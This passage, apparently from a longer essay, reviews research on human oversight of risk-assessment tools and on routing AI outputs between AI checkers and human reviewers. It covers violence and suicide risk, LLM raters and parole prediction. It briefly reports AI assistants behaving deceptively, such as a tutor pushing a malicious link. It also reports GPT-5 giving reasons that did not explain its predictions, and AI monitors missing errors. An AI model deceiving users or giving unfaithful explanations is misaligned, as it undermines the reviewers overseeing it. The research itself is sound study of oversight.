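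Green also argues that such rules can do harm, because they make a flawed tool seem safe enough to use. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their discretion. The court was worried about the tool's errors and biases, but Green points out that judges often depart from risk scores in ways that are harsher on Black defendants, so adding a judge may not fix a tool that is too inaccurate to use alone. Oversight rules can also let an agency take credit when the algorithm works and blame the front-line worker when it fails, even though that worker didn't choose the tool or set the workload.

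The evidence doesn't support the strongest version of this argument. Green acknowledges the Allegheny County study, in which workers caught many wrong scores. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI. Oversight can therefore work under some conditions, but a law can't create those conditions by requiring a human to be present.

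Green would instead require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for important decisions, and to provide evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the tool only if it was approved. For VioGén, useful evidence would include officers' ratings, recorded before they saw the formula's level, and later checks on which was more accurate.

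## Who rates the items and who combines them

In structured professional judgment (SPJ), the assessor both rates the items and combines the ratings, whereas in Spain's VioGén system, police officers rate the items and a formula combines the ratings. An organisation can give each job to a person or a machine.

In 1966, the psychologist Jack Sawyer reviewed studies that compared clinical and statistical prediction, and sorted them by how people had collected the information as well as by how they had combined it. He suggested that clinicians may contribute most by making judgments for a formula to combine. In Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, a formula made better use of doctors' biopsy ratings than the doctors did. Einhorn called this approach "expert measurement and mechanical combination".

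| Who rates | Who combines | Example | What it needs to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | SPJ | Clear rating rules and an assessor who weighs the items consistently |
| Person | Formula | VioGén | Raters who apply the rules in the same way, and past cases with known outcomes |
| AI | Person | An AI rates the items and a professional decides the risk level | AI ratings as good as a trained person's, and a professional with time to check them against the file |
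| AI | AI or formula | An AI reads a parole hearing and predicts rearrest | Tests against real outcomes, repeated when the AI changes |

The past cases a formula needs can be hard to get. Bigan and Dufour write in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* that training a predictive model usually takes data on hundreds or thousands of patients. Weighting the items equally avoids the training, but someone still has to check whether the total predicts anything.

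Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, don't fit neatly into Sawyer's scheme. A formula gives the same answer whenever the ratings are the same, and anyone can follow the calculation. A language model also combines information by computation, but nobody has written down the rule it uses, and a small change in the wording of its input can alter its answer.

### People rate, a formula combines

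*Clinician Suicide Risk Assessment for Prediction of Suicide Attempt* (Bentley, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) shows how much accuracy clinicians can lose when they combine their own observations to assess suicide risk. The American study used the records of 89,957 patients at 12 hospitals. Nonacs (2025) summarises the results in *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians’ Assessments of Suicide Risk*.

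The 2,577 clinicians asked patients about suicidal thoughts, plans and behaviour, and noted other factors that might raise or lower the risk. They then rated each patient's overall risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers trained models on the 87 items the clinicians had recorded, and compared the best models with the clinicians' overall ratings. They counted a suicide attempt if it led to an emergency department visit within 90 days.

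| Setting | Patients who attempted suicide | AUC of clinicians' overall ratings (95% interval) | AUC of model using their 87 items (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient | 0.12% | 0.77 (0.72 to 0.81) | 0.87 (0.83 to 0.90) |
| Inpatient | 0.79% | 0.64 (0.59 to 0.69) | 0.79 (0.74 to 0.84) |
| Emergency department | 2.40% | 0.60 (0.55 to 0.64) | 0.76 (0.72 to 0.80) |

The clinicians had written down all the information that the model used, yet the model did clearly better in every setting, and the results were similar over 180 days. In the violence research, by contrast, assessors' summary ratings did about as well as item totals.

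How the items were weighted may explain some of the difference. Violence researchers mostly added up the items, while Bentley and colleagues had enough patients to learn how much each item should count. That matters when some items are much more informative than others. *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration* (Saulnier, Bagge and colleagues, 2025) examined 269,374 evaluations of American veterans. Suicidal thoughts, access to a gun and preparations for suicide were associated with later suicide, but protective factors such as hope and social support were not associated with lower risk after adjustment. A clinician who lowers a rating because a patient sounds hopeful may therefore make it less accurate.

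The four-level scale could also account for part of the gap. Suppose the outpatient model's scores follow two bell curves, one for patients who will attempt suicide and one for those who won't. If the scores are sorted into four levels, with 90% of the patients who won't attempt suicide at the lowest level, 7% at the next, 2% at the third and 1% at the top, the model's AUC falls from 0.87 to 0.77, the same as the clinicians'. In emergency departments, the same sorting would reduce the model's AUC from 0.76 to 0.65, still above the clinicians' 0.60. A finer scale might therefore have helped the clinicians a lot with outpatients, if they rated nearly all of them as minimal risk, but it would probably not have closed the gap in emergency departments.

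Treatment may also have prevented some of the suicide attempts that clinicians correctly warned about, making those warnings look wrong. This affects the model less because the researchers fitted it to what happened after any treatment, so it could learn which patients attempted suicide despite the help they got. The clinicians may instead have been judging what would happen without help.

Even the model's flags would usually be false alarms. Under the same bell-curve assumption, using the model to flag the top 5% of 100,000 outpatients would catch about 57 of the 120 who attempt suicide within 90 days. It would also flag about 5,000 who do not, so only about one flag in 88 would be correct. A score only as accurate as the clinicians' ratings would catch about 33 of the 120. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), in *Suicide risk assessment*, conclude from recent meta-analyses that neither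 clinicians, risk scores nor AI can predict suicidal behaviour accurately enough.

A formula does not always predict better than the people who supply its ratings. *Accuracy of individual and combined risk-scale items in the prediction of repetition* tested items from several scales for predicting whether someone would harm themselves again. The combined items did no better than an overall judgment by the clinician or the patient.

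A formula can also take a human assessment as an input. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning to Predict Risk* (Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues, 2022) covers 120,398 hospital encounters in which staff asked patients a standard set of questions about suicide. Combining the results with predictions from a model based on health records worked better than using either alone. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment, Patient Self-report* covers 1,818 emergency patients. Models using a short questionnaire that patients filled in themselves significantly improved prediction, especially when the researchers added health records, clinicians' assessments or both.

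An organisation reviewing AI outputs could copy this design by collecting the reviewer's ratings and the AI score separately, then combining them with a tested formula. The reviewer would never see the score and so could not defer to it. The organisation would need enough past outputs with known faults to set the formula's weights. This suggestion is an inference from the suicide research.

A formula applied consistently can still give an individual an arbitrary result. Two formulas may be equally accurate overall but give the same prisoner different predictions, so the result depends on which one the developers happened to choose. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines this problem in RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, and proposes a "lowest-risk policy". Giving prisoners the benefit of the doubt in this way may be fairer to them,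 but it will also lower the predicted risk of some people who go on to reoffend.

### AI rates, people combine

Rating takes time because someone has to read the whole file. If AI could do that part, the professional could concentrate on the final judgment. Acklin, Topping and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment*. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with the TRAP-18, the SPJ instrument for possible lone attackers.

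GPT-4o could describe the TRAP-18 but got its items wrong, so the team gave it a 2,430-word guide. The model then rated a disguised real case in under two minutes. Two trained people rated the same case, one in two and a half hours and the other in three.

All three raters agreed on the eight warning behaviours. They agreed, for example, that the man had made a direct threat but had shown no sudden burst of activity. They agreed less on the ten longer-standing characteristics.

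| Raters | Characteristics rated the same | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Human 1 and Human 2 | 8 of 10 | 0.58 |
| Human 1 and GPT-4o | 8 of 10 | 0.62 |
| Human 2 and GPT-4o | 6 of 10 | 0.23 |

With only ten items, one more disagreement can lower kappa by almost 0.2, so these figures are very rough. Some disagreements came from vague items. For example, the human raters disagreed about whether the man's four marriages counted as a failure to form a lasting intimate bond.

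The team also found that fixing one item could change the model's ratings of others. GPT-4o had wrongly rated "failure to affiliate" with a group as present, perhaps because of the negative wording, so the team changed the phrase to "rejection by". The model then rated that item correctly, but it also changed its answers on two unedited items. It now rated a history of criminal violence as present, although both humans had rated it absent, and its kappa with Human 1 fell from 0.62 to 0.48. Anyone who edits an AI's instructions therefore needs to retest every item.

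Another weakness of the instructions was that they allowed GPT-4o to answer "unknown" but also told it to rate a factor as absent if the evidence was unclear. Laake and colleagues' study of young people in institutions suggests this is risky, because violence tended to be more common after "don't know" than after "no".

One case can show that the method is feasible but not that it is reliable. The team's independence is also limited, because Acklin was Human 1, whose ratings served as the standard, and another team member owns the TRAP-18 and earns income from it. No one checked the ratings against later violence. Newer models may follow rating rules better, but this needs to be tested on many cases.

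*AI-Enabled Forensic Risk Assessment* describes a later prototype that rates the TRAP-18 items, justifies each rating, estimates a probability and drafts the formulation. Its ratings of the warning behaviours agreed closely with those of human raters. However, a professional who receives a probability and a formulation has little left to combine. They are reviewing a computed answer, and they face the same temptation to accept it as VioGén's officers. To leave the combining to a person, the system would have to stop after the ratings and show the evidence for each one.

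Even then, the professional depends on what the AI found in the file. If the AI had left out the police statements about gas, Daniel's assessor might have accepted his story that both attacks were about noise. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* (Hudon, 2026) reports that GPT-4 omitted at least one clinically relevant point from 47% of clinical summaries in one study. In another, GPT-4 Turbo wrote discharge summaries with fewer invented details than doctors' summaries but about twice as many omissions. Newer models invent less but still leave things out.

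Omissions are hard to notice because a fluent summary looks complete. Hudon therefore supports AI for tasks that a person can check and undo, such as building a timeline or an index, and finds too little evidence to let it shape the expert's opinion. Item ratings seem to fall between these two uses. A professional can easily check a rating that cites a page, but confirming that a factor is absent may mean reading the whole file, which uses up the time the AI saved.

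The studies here either measured how well AI ratings match human ones or showed only that a system can produce ratings. None tested whether professionals make better final judgments when AI has rated the items.

### When AI gives the overall rating

The pilot study *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, by Shai Farber, compared complete assessments by three criminologists and three AI models (Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini). They read 10 invented cases and rated each person's risk from 1 to 5. The models' ratings averaged 3.4, compared with 2.8 for the criminologists. The models also agreed with each other more than the criminologists did, with a reliability of 0.79 against 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement.

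The models put more weight on the past. In one case, a criminologist noted that the patient had controlled his impulses much better over the previous six months, while Claude stressed the patient's recurring violence. The models also recommended intensive treatment more often and a gradual return to the community less often.

These results can't show which ratings were more accurate, because invented people have no real outcomes. The models' higher ratings could be more accurate if the criminologists were too optimistic about recent progress, or less accurate if the models gave old violence too much weight. The models' close agreement with each other doesn't settle this, since models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes.

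The pilot is also weak evidence of how well current AI can use the HCR-20, because its models date from September 2024 and were given general instructions without the manual that explains how to rate each item. Some of the published figures can't be right. For example, the study reports that 15% of the criminologists' 30 ratings were at the lowest level, which would be four and a half ratings.

Farber proposes that AI produce a baseline score and a clinician then adjust it. This resembles the override systems used in probation more than SPJ, and in most studies those overrides did not improve accuracy. A clinician would need evidence that the adjustments helped, which a comparison of average ratings can't provide.

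A newer pilot, *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026), compared recommendations from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 parole cases. It covers more cases but measures agreement with the decision-makers, so an AI that repeated all their mistakes would score perfectly.

### GPT-5 and the parole hearings

*Computational Clinical Judgment* (Laqueur and Copus, 2026) provides a stronger test because it uses real outcomes. Laqueur and Copus asked seven language models to read transcripts of 113 parole hearings and assess each person's risk of rearrest. They compared the answers with those of a statistical model trained on 4,000 cases and 91 variables from official records. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, did better than the statistical model, although nobody had trained it on arrest outcomes for this task.

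The statistical model was a strong comparison. It was probably a version of the one described in UC Davis Health's *Artificial intelligence could aid in evaluating parole decisions* (2023). Laqueur and others trained that model on data from 4,168 people paroled in New York between 2012 and 2015, using facts such as age, sentence and previous arrests to predict any arrest within three years.

GPT-5's success challenges the old assumption that good prediction needs a formula fitted to past cases. A small service with few records could not build such a formula, but it could ask a language model. The service would still need to check the model's predictions against actual outcomes, and 113 cases leave a lot of uncertainty. If 40% of the people were rearrested, an AUC of about 0.70 would have a margin of error of roughly ±0.10.

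GPT-5 and the statistical model also used different information. A transcript may show that a man has fallen out with the brother he plans to live with, a detail that no official database records. GPT-5 may have outperformed the statistical model because it had better information, because it combined the information better, or both.

*Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) used AI to measure features of residents' language in low-security correctional facilities, and a statistical model to combine the measurements. These helped to predict reoffending, which the other available data predicted poorly.

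Language models have done less well with structured data. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), GPT-4o mini predicted which defendants were most likely to reoffend, using the same kind of data as a conventional model, but its predictions added nothing. Its explanations focused mostly on past arrests and convictions, which did not predict reoffending among these defendants. Brown, Yan and colleagues likewise found in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* that language models predicted patients' outcomes from health records less well than models trained on local data.

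GPT-4o mini is a small, older model, so GPT-5 might have done better with the same data. Researchers could test this directly by giving GPT-5 only the 91 variables, then giving a statistical model GPT-5's ratings of the transcripts. The first step would measure only how well GPT-5 combines facts, and the second would show how much the transcripts add.

### Why unreliable reasons matter to a reviewer

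Laqueur and Copus also found that GPT-5's stated reasons did not reliably explain its predictions. This is a serious problem for a reviewer who checks those reasons to decide whether to trust a prediction.

Suppose an AI rates a prisoner, Marcus, as low risk and explains that he has a job waiting. The reviewer phones the employer, confirms the offer and approves the rating. But the rating may have depended on how politely Marcus spoke at his hearing. In that case the call confirmed a fact about Marcus without testing the prediction, and an equally polite but far more dangerous man might get the same rating.

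The reviewer can also make the opposite mistake. If the employer has withdrawn the offer, the reviewer may override the rating, which would be harmful if the rating actually came from Marcus's age and clean recent record and those facts justified it. Reviewers may therefore accept bad predictions and reject good ones, even when they check every reason carefully.

If the AI gives a person's job as a reason for a low rating, a reviewer can test that reason by removing the job from the transcript and running the AI again. If the rating doesn't change, the job may not have mattered, or it may have been one of several facts that were each enough for a low rating, so the reviewer should also try removing those facts together. The reviewer should also run the AI several times on the original transcript to see how much its answer varies by chance.

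People's reasons can also be unreliable. In the study by Cheng, Haag and Olver, raters agreed closely on risk levels while apparently relying on different items. AI is easier to test than a person in one respect, because an organisation can't erase one fact from an assessor's memory and ask for a fresh judgment.

The AI's reasons for a rating can still be useful when they are unreliable, if the reviewer treats them as leads. Whether Marcus has a job may be relevant to his risk even if it had no effect on the AI's rating. The reviewer can check his employment, decide how much it should count, and look for evidence the AI didn't mention. This takes longer than approving the AI's explanation because the reviewer is making part of the assessment.

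If the AI rated each item separately and a fixed formula combined the ratings, the score would be easier to explain. The record would show that Marcus got, say, two points for unstable housing and none for employment, and the item points would fully account for his total. The AI's explanation for a rating might still be unreliable, but the reviewer could check the rating against the file and see how it affected the total.

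## Dividing AI outputs between automatic checks and human reviewers

An organisation that handles thousands of AI outputs a day can't have a person check each one, so it can have an automatic checker, itself an AI, examine them all and send only some to human reviewers. Routing is the rule for whether the checker's verdict or a human reviewer's is used for each output.

A routing rule selects the cases for human review, so reviewers don't have to spot the wrong verdicts before deciding to step in. With an override, reviewers pick the cases themselves, as probation officers did when they chose which scores to change. In most studies, their choices did not improve accuracy.

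Three studies from 2025 and 2026 tested routing. It clearly helped in the first, made almost no difference in the second, and on average did slightly worse than the better single source in the third. The studies are not independent, because Rishub Jain was a lead author of all three. They are direct evidence about AI review, but none involved violence risk.

### How confidence-based routing works

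The AI checker gives each output a verdict, such as "accurate" or "inaccurate", and a confidence. It can state how sure it is, or the organisation can run it many times on the same output and count how often it reaches the same verdict. Verdicts above a certain confidence stand, and people judge the rest. The organisation chooses the threshold from past cases:

1. Collect past outputs with known correct verdicts.
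2. Record the AI's verdict and confidence for each one, and have people judge the same outputs.
3. For each possible threshold, count the correct verdicts if people's answers replaced the AI's at or below it.
4. Keep the threshold with the highest count, then test it on outputs that played no part in the choice.

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 past outputs.

| AI's confidence | Outputs | AI right | People right |
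|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 600 | 570 | 510 |
| Above 70%, up to 90% | 250 | 200 | 195 |
| 70% or less | 150 | 85 | 105 |

The AI alone gets 855 right, and people alone get 810. If people judge only the 150 outputs in the bottom row, the total rises to 570 + 200 + 105 = 875. If they also judge the middle row, the total falls to 870, because they do slightly worse than the AI there. The best threshold is therefore 70%, and people have to judge only 15% of the outputs. The last step matters because the gap between 875 and 870 could easily be luck.

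### A gain in fact-checking

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given users. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained for the task. It searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. If 24 of 40 valid runs returned "accurate", the final verdict was "accurate" with 60% confidence.

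The team recruited the 475 human raters through Prolific, a website for paid studies, without selecting them for skill at fact-checking. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of the five or six who judged each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when people judged the sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less.

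The whole gain came from 280 sentences. The middle row of the table follows from the published figures in the other two.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Human majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% or less | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

People found the 280 sentences harder than the others too, but their accuracy fell much less than the AI's. Using their verdicts produced 280 × (0.713 − 0.605), or about 30, more correct answers. Thirty sentences out of 1,918 is 1.6 percentage points, which is the difference between 87.7% and 89.3%. (An appendix puts the majority's overall accuracy at 84.7% instead of 80.6%. The gain depends only on the 280 routed sentences.)

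Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so 89.3% is probably a little too high. But a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing one exact threshold.

### Showing evidence without the verdict

The AI had done worse than people on the 280 sentences, but its searches might still have found something useful. To test this, Jain and colleagues ran ten more experiments with separate groups of about 72 raters. One group worked without the AI's output, and the others saw different parts of it, from search results alone to the full set of quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence.

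Showing raters the search results and the selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy on these sentences. Raters who had this help were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for raters who worked alone. The table shows how individual raters did when the AI's verdict was right and when it was wrong. The 45% figure is a rough calculation from the other published results.

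| What raters saw | AI was right | AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

The raters who saw the verdicts did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong. On sentences chosen for the AI's low confidence, its verdicts were wrong about 40% of the time, so the losses nearly cancelled the gains. Showing a verdict with a confidence level but no reasoning also caused significant over-reliance. When raters saw the verdict alone, their accuracy on the AI's mistakes fell, but not by a statistically significant amount.

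This is probably because a rater can accept a verdict without thinking it through, but has to compare a quotation with the sentence. Suppose a sentence claims that a bridge opened in 1932, and the AI finds a web page saying that builders finished it in 1932 and it opened the following spring. If the AI misreads the page and calls the sentence accurate, a hurried rater may agree. A rater who sees only the quotation has to work out the opening date and may notice that the sentence is wrong. The AI's search still saves that rater time, even though the AI misread the page.

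Raters over-relied on the AI even though the screen warned them that its information could be misleading. In a further experiment, the researchers offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse where the AI was wrong.

Another group saw two AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. This debate neither helped raters nor caused over-reliance. It was twice as long as the next longest form of help, so raters may have ignored it.

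Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings with the quotations displayed and took a majority vote. On the 280 sentences, the majority was right 84.5% of the time, and routing with this help reached 91.3% accuracy overall.

### Why the benefit faded with practice

Some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% probably came from practice, because raters from the earlier experiments could take part again in the round that produced the higher figure. When the researchers later tested the same pool without help, individual accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and routing to the unassisted majority reached 90.3%. Practice alone could therefore account for about half of the two-point rise, although the number of ratings per sentence also differed.

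In this later round, the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Unassisted raters were right on 74.1% of individual judgments about the 280 sentences, slightly more than the earlier raters got right with the quotations. These later raters may have learned to find good evidence themselves, though the study didn't test this. The full package with verdicts and confidence now lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

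An organisation that tests a review tool on new staff may therefore find a benefit that disappears within months. It would need to repeat the comparison as reviewers gain experience, and again when the AI changes.

### Almost no gain across a wider range of tasks

Fact-checking suits routing because a patient person with a search engine can often find the answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 items from nine sources. Most were questions with known answers, on subjects ranging from graduate-level science to the plots of long stories. Another 306 were transcripts of conversations or tasks involving AI assistants, and raters judged whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

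The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and 420 people recruited through Prolific provided the unassisted human answers. The team dropped one set of 300 questions from the routing test because the AI got almost all of them right. The team then fitted the thresholds on 40% of the remaining items and measured accuracy on the other 952, which is a fairer test than Jain and colleagues could run.

On those 952 items, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, about four more correct items than the AI alone, which is too few to distinguish from chance. The rules used the AI's answer for at least 93% of items, so they had little effect. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

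Xu and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini split each item into about nine smaller questions, answer them, and pass any answer with a confidence below 80% to a person. The model then combined all the answers into one. The team tested this on items where the AI had been least confident. Splitting helped with items that required several separate facts, raising human accuracy on one set from 45% to 55%, though that set had only 20 items.

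On the 17 transcripts of possibly deceptive assistants, the method got every answer wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor chatted about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten questions about topics like weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. None of the questions was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so no person considered it.

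SPJ assessors work from a list of questions set before they open the file, so the subject of a conversation can't lead them to leave out the question that matters. A fixed list might prevent the same failure in AI review, but this is an inference from how SPJ works, and Xu and colleagues didn't test such a list.

### The most that routing can gain

Even a perfect routing rule is limited to choosing between the two answers it has. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured this limit on 3,957 items. The tasks included judging whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and which of two replies a user would prefer. Nearly a third of the items were questions about cultural knowledge.

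The team recruited 416 people through Prolific and took the most common answer among three raters for each item. These groups of three were right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, was right on 65.3%. Their accuracy was similar, but they disagreed on many items. The cells where both were right or both were wrong can be calculated from the published figures.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
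|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Switching to people's answers would fix an error on 12.7% of items and introduce one on 15.5%. A perfect rule would switch to people's answers whenever they fix an error, and only then, raising accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%.

The general limit on the gain from routing follows from the same table. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *u* the share of items the AI gets wrong and people get right, and *h* the share the AI gets right and people get wrong. People's accuracy is then *a* + *u* − *h*, and perfect routing reaches *a* + *u*, which is *u* more than the AI alone and *h* more than people alone. Unless the answers themselves change, routing can therefore beat the more accurate of the two by at most the smaller of *u* and *h*, here 12.7 points.

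A real rule catches only some of the useful corrections and lets in some harmful ones:

*accuracy with routing = a + pu − qh*

Here *p* is the share of possible useful corrections that the rule sends to people, and *q* is the share of possible harmful ones. If *p* is 60% and *q* is 40%, accuracy is 65.3% + 7.6% − 6.2% = 66.7%, a gain of only 1.4 points, even though the rule is clearly better than chance at telling useful corrections from harmful ones.

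The rule can improve on the AI only if *p*/*q* is greater than *h*/*u*. For Shi and colleagues' items, the rule must be at least 1.2 times as likely to pick out a useful correction as a harmful one. In Xu and colleagues' study, where people were much less accurate than the AI, it would have to be about three times as likely. That fits the losses Vaccaro and colleagues found where the AI was better than the humans.

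The limit also shrinks as AI improves, since people can't correct more errors than the AI makes. If a checker is right 99% of the time, perfect routing adds at most one percentage point of accuracy. That point could still matter a lot if the remaining errors include dangerous outputs.

A second AI could also act as the reviewer, but people's corrections were more useful in this study. On the items kept for testing, perfect routing between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash would have reached 74.9%, compared with 79.1% between Sonnet and people. The two AI models tended to make the same mistakes. A less accurate reviewer can therefore be more useful if its errors differ from those of the model it checks.

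### How much of the possible gain real rules achieved

Actual routing rules fell far short of the limit. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure, method of rescaling the confidence, and pairing of people with an AI. For each combination, they counted only the rule that did best on the test items, which should have inflated routing's measured accuracy. Even so, routing was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

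The comparison is also demanding because the better source varied between tasks, and an organisation may not know in advance which it is. The best rule reached 68.0%, about 0.9 points higher than using Sonnet for all 3,163 test items. The gain was larger on questions that required searching for facts, where routing between Sonnet and unassisted people raised accuracy from 81.2% to 86.2%. This suggests that Jain and colleagues succeeded partly because of the task they chose.

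Some rules failed because they almost never sent items to people. One rule for Gemini, fitted on earlier items, assigned every test item to the AI and so missed all 418 useful human corrections. Other rules failed because the AI was confidently wrong. In 39 cases where a household robot should have refused an instruction, people answered correctly but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five runs. A rule based on the AI's consistency would not have sent any of these cases to a person.

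Another option is to route items by the type of problem instead of the AI's confidence. Xu and colleagues noticed that people were better at catching social manipulation, such as an assistant fishing for a researcher's email address, while the AI was better at catching suspicious links and code. Shi and colleagues turned such patterns into written instructions for an AI that read each question and decided who should answer it. Across the eight sets of items, this rule scored an average of 1.1 points lower than the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Patterns from one collection of tasks evidently didn't carry over well to another.

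### Why good calibration does not guarantee good routing

A checker is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that verdicts with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Even a perfectly calibrated checker can be useless for deciding which outputs to send to human reviewers.

Suppose two AI checkers each judge 700 of the same 1,000 outputs correctly. Checker A reports 70% confidence in every verdict. Checker B reports 90% confidence on half of the outputs, where it is right on 450 of 500, and 50% on the other half, where it is right on 250 of 500. Both checkers are perfectly calibrated. Human reviewers are right on 65% of the outputs in each half.

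With Checker A, the organisation can send people everything or nothing, so at best it keeps the AI's 700 correct verdicts. With Checker B, it can send people the half with 50% confidence and get 775 correct verdicts, 450 from the AI and 325 from people. Now suppose Checker B reports 99% and 95% for the same two halves. It is then badly calibrated, but sending people everything below 97% still gives 775. Routing depends on whether the AI is less confident when it is wrong, which an AUC can measure by comparing the confidence of right and wrong verdicts.

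Xu and colleagues found something close to Checker A in a deception-detection task. Rescaling the AI's confidence brought it, on average, within about five percentage points of the actual success rate. Yet every measure of confidence had an AUC of about 0.50, so a threshold would have picked out errors no better than chance. Rescaling can't fix this because it changes the confidence values without making it easier to tell which verdicts are wrong.

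In Shi and colleagues' study, the AI models' stated confidence had AUCs of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. These are similar to the AUCs of violence risk instruments, but they weren't high enough to make routing reliable. After rescaling, the confidence was well calibrated across all tasks together, but within single tasks it was still off by an average of 14 to 18 percentage points. An organisation that reviews only one kind of output would face this larger error.

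Routing needs a confidence score that identifies the AI's errors well, but it also needs people to do better than the AI on the cases they receive. Cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. If people were right on 45% of Checker B's uncertain half, sending it to them would reduce the total correct to 450 + 225 = 675. On questions about culture where Sonnet's five runs disagreed widely, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 33 items, and the reverse was true on 17. On reasoning puzzles with the same kind of disagreement, Sonnet was right and people wrong on 17 items, and the reverse was true on 11.

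The best possible rule sends a case to a person when the person is more likely than the AI to be right. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove that the router, the system that assigns cases, therefore needs estimates fine enough to identify where each is better. Calibrating the AI and the person separately isn't enough. Identifying those cases gets harder as the person becomes more expert, and may be impossible to do perfectly when the person relies on information the router can't see. In Allegheny County, for example, a router with only the county's records could not have known which callers had told the hotline workers something decisive.

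Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a more general limit for yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose a fixed rule combines calibrated probabilities from two or more sources, which could be people or AI systems. Unless the rule nearly always follows the same source, there are situations in which it does worse than the least accurate of them. Calibration alone therefore can't guarantee that a combination is safe, and an organisation has to test it on its own cases. The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't mean that combining usually fails. Peng and colleagues note one arrangement that does come with guarantees, in which one party corrects only the other's "obvious" errors, such as the one in Meehl's broken-leg example.

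### When help removes the useful corrections

Helping people make more useful corrections could raise the limit on what routing can gain, but the two kinds of help that Shi and colleagues tried both seem to have led to fewer.

In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. The researchers shuffled the order and hid the AI's confidence to discourage raters from just following its top answer. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The instructions kept the parts relevant to the purpose of the review, to avoid the failure Xu and colleagues had seen with deception.

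| Accuracy of the human majority | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| All items, three possible answers from Sonnet | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All items, task split up by Gemini | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With help, people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so an organisation that looked only at that figure would conclude that the help was harmless. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items, and people with help were right on 20.6% of those, so useful corrections were possible on only about 7% of all items, down from 12.7%. The maximum accuracy possible with perfect routing fell from 78.0% to about 72.5%.

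Listing alternative answers did little to make raters consider them. On a set of items about deception, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of the raters who picked from the list chose the right one. Splitting the task into parts often left raters with little to do. On the culture questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly approved its work.

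The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so some of the difference could come from who took part. Still, the pattern matches what Jain and colleagues found when raters saw the AI's verdicts, and Xu and colleagues found a milder version of it. When raters saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on items the AI got right and by 5.3 points on items it got wrong, though the second gain could be due to chance.

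Neither later study tested quotations without a verdict, the one kind of help that had worked for Jain and colleagues, so the evidence for it comes from a single task and raters new to that task. Shi and colleagues recommend trying such quotations more widely, and also asking people for their own judgment before they see any advice.

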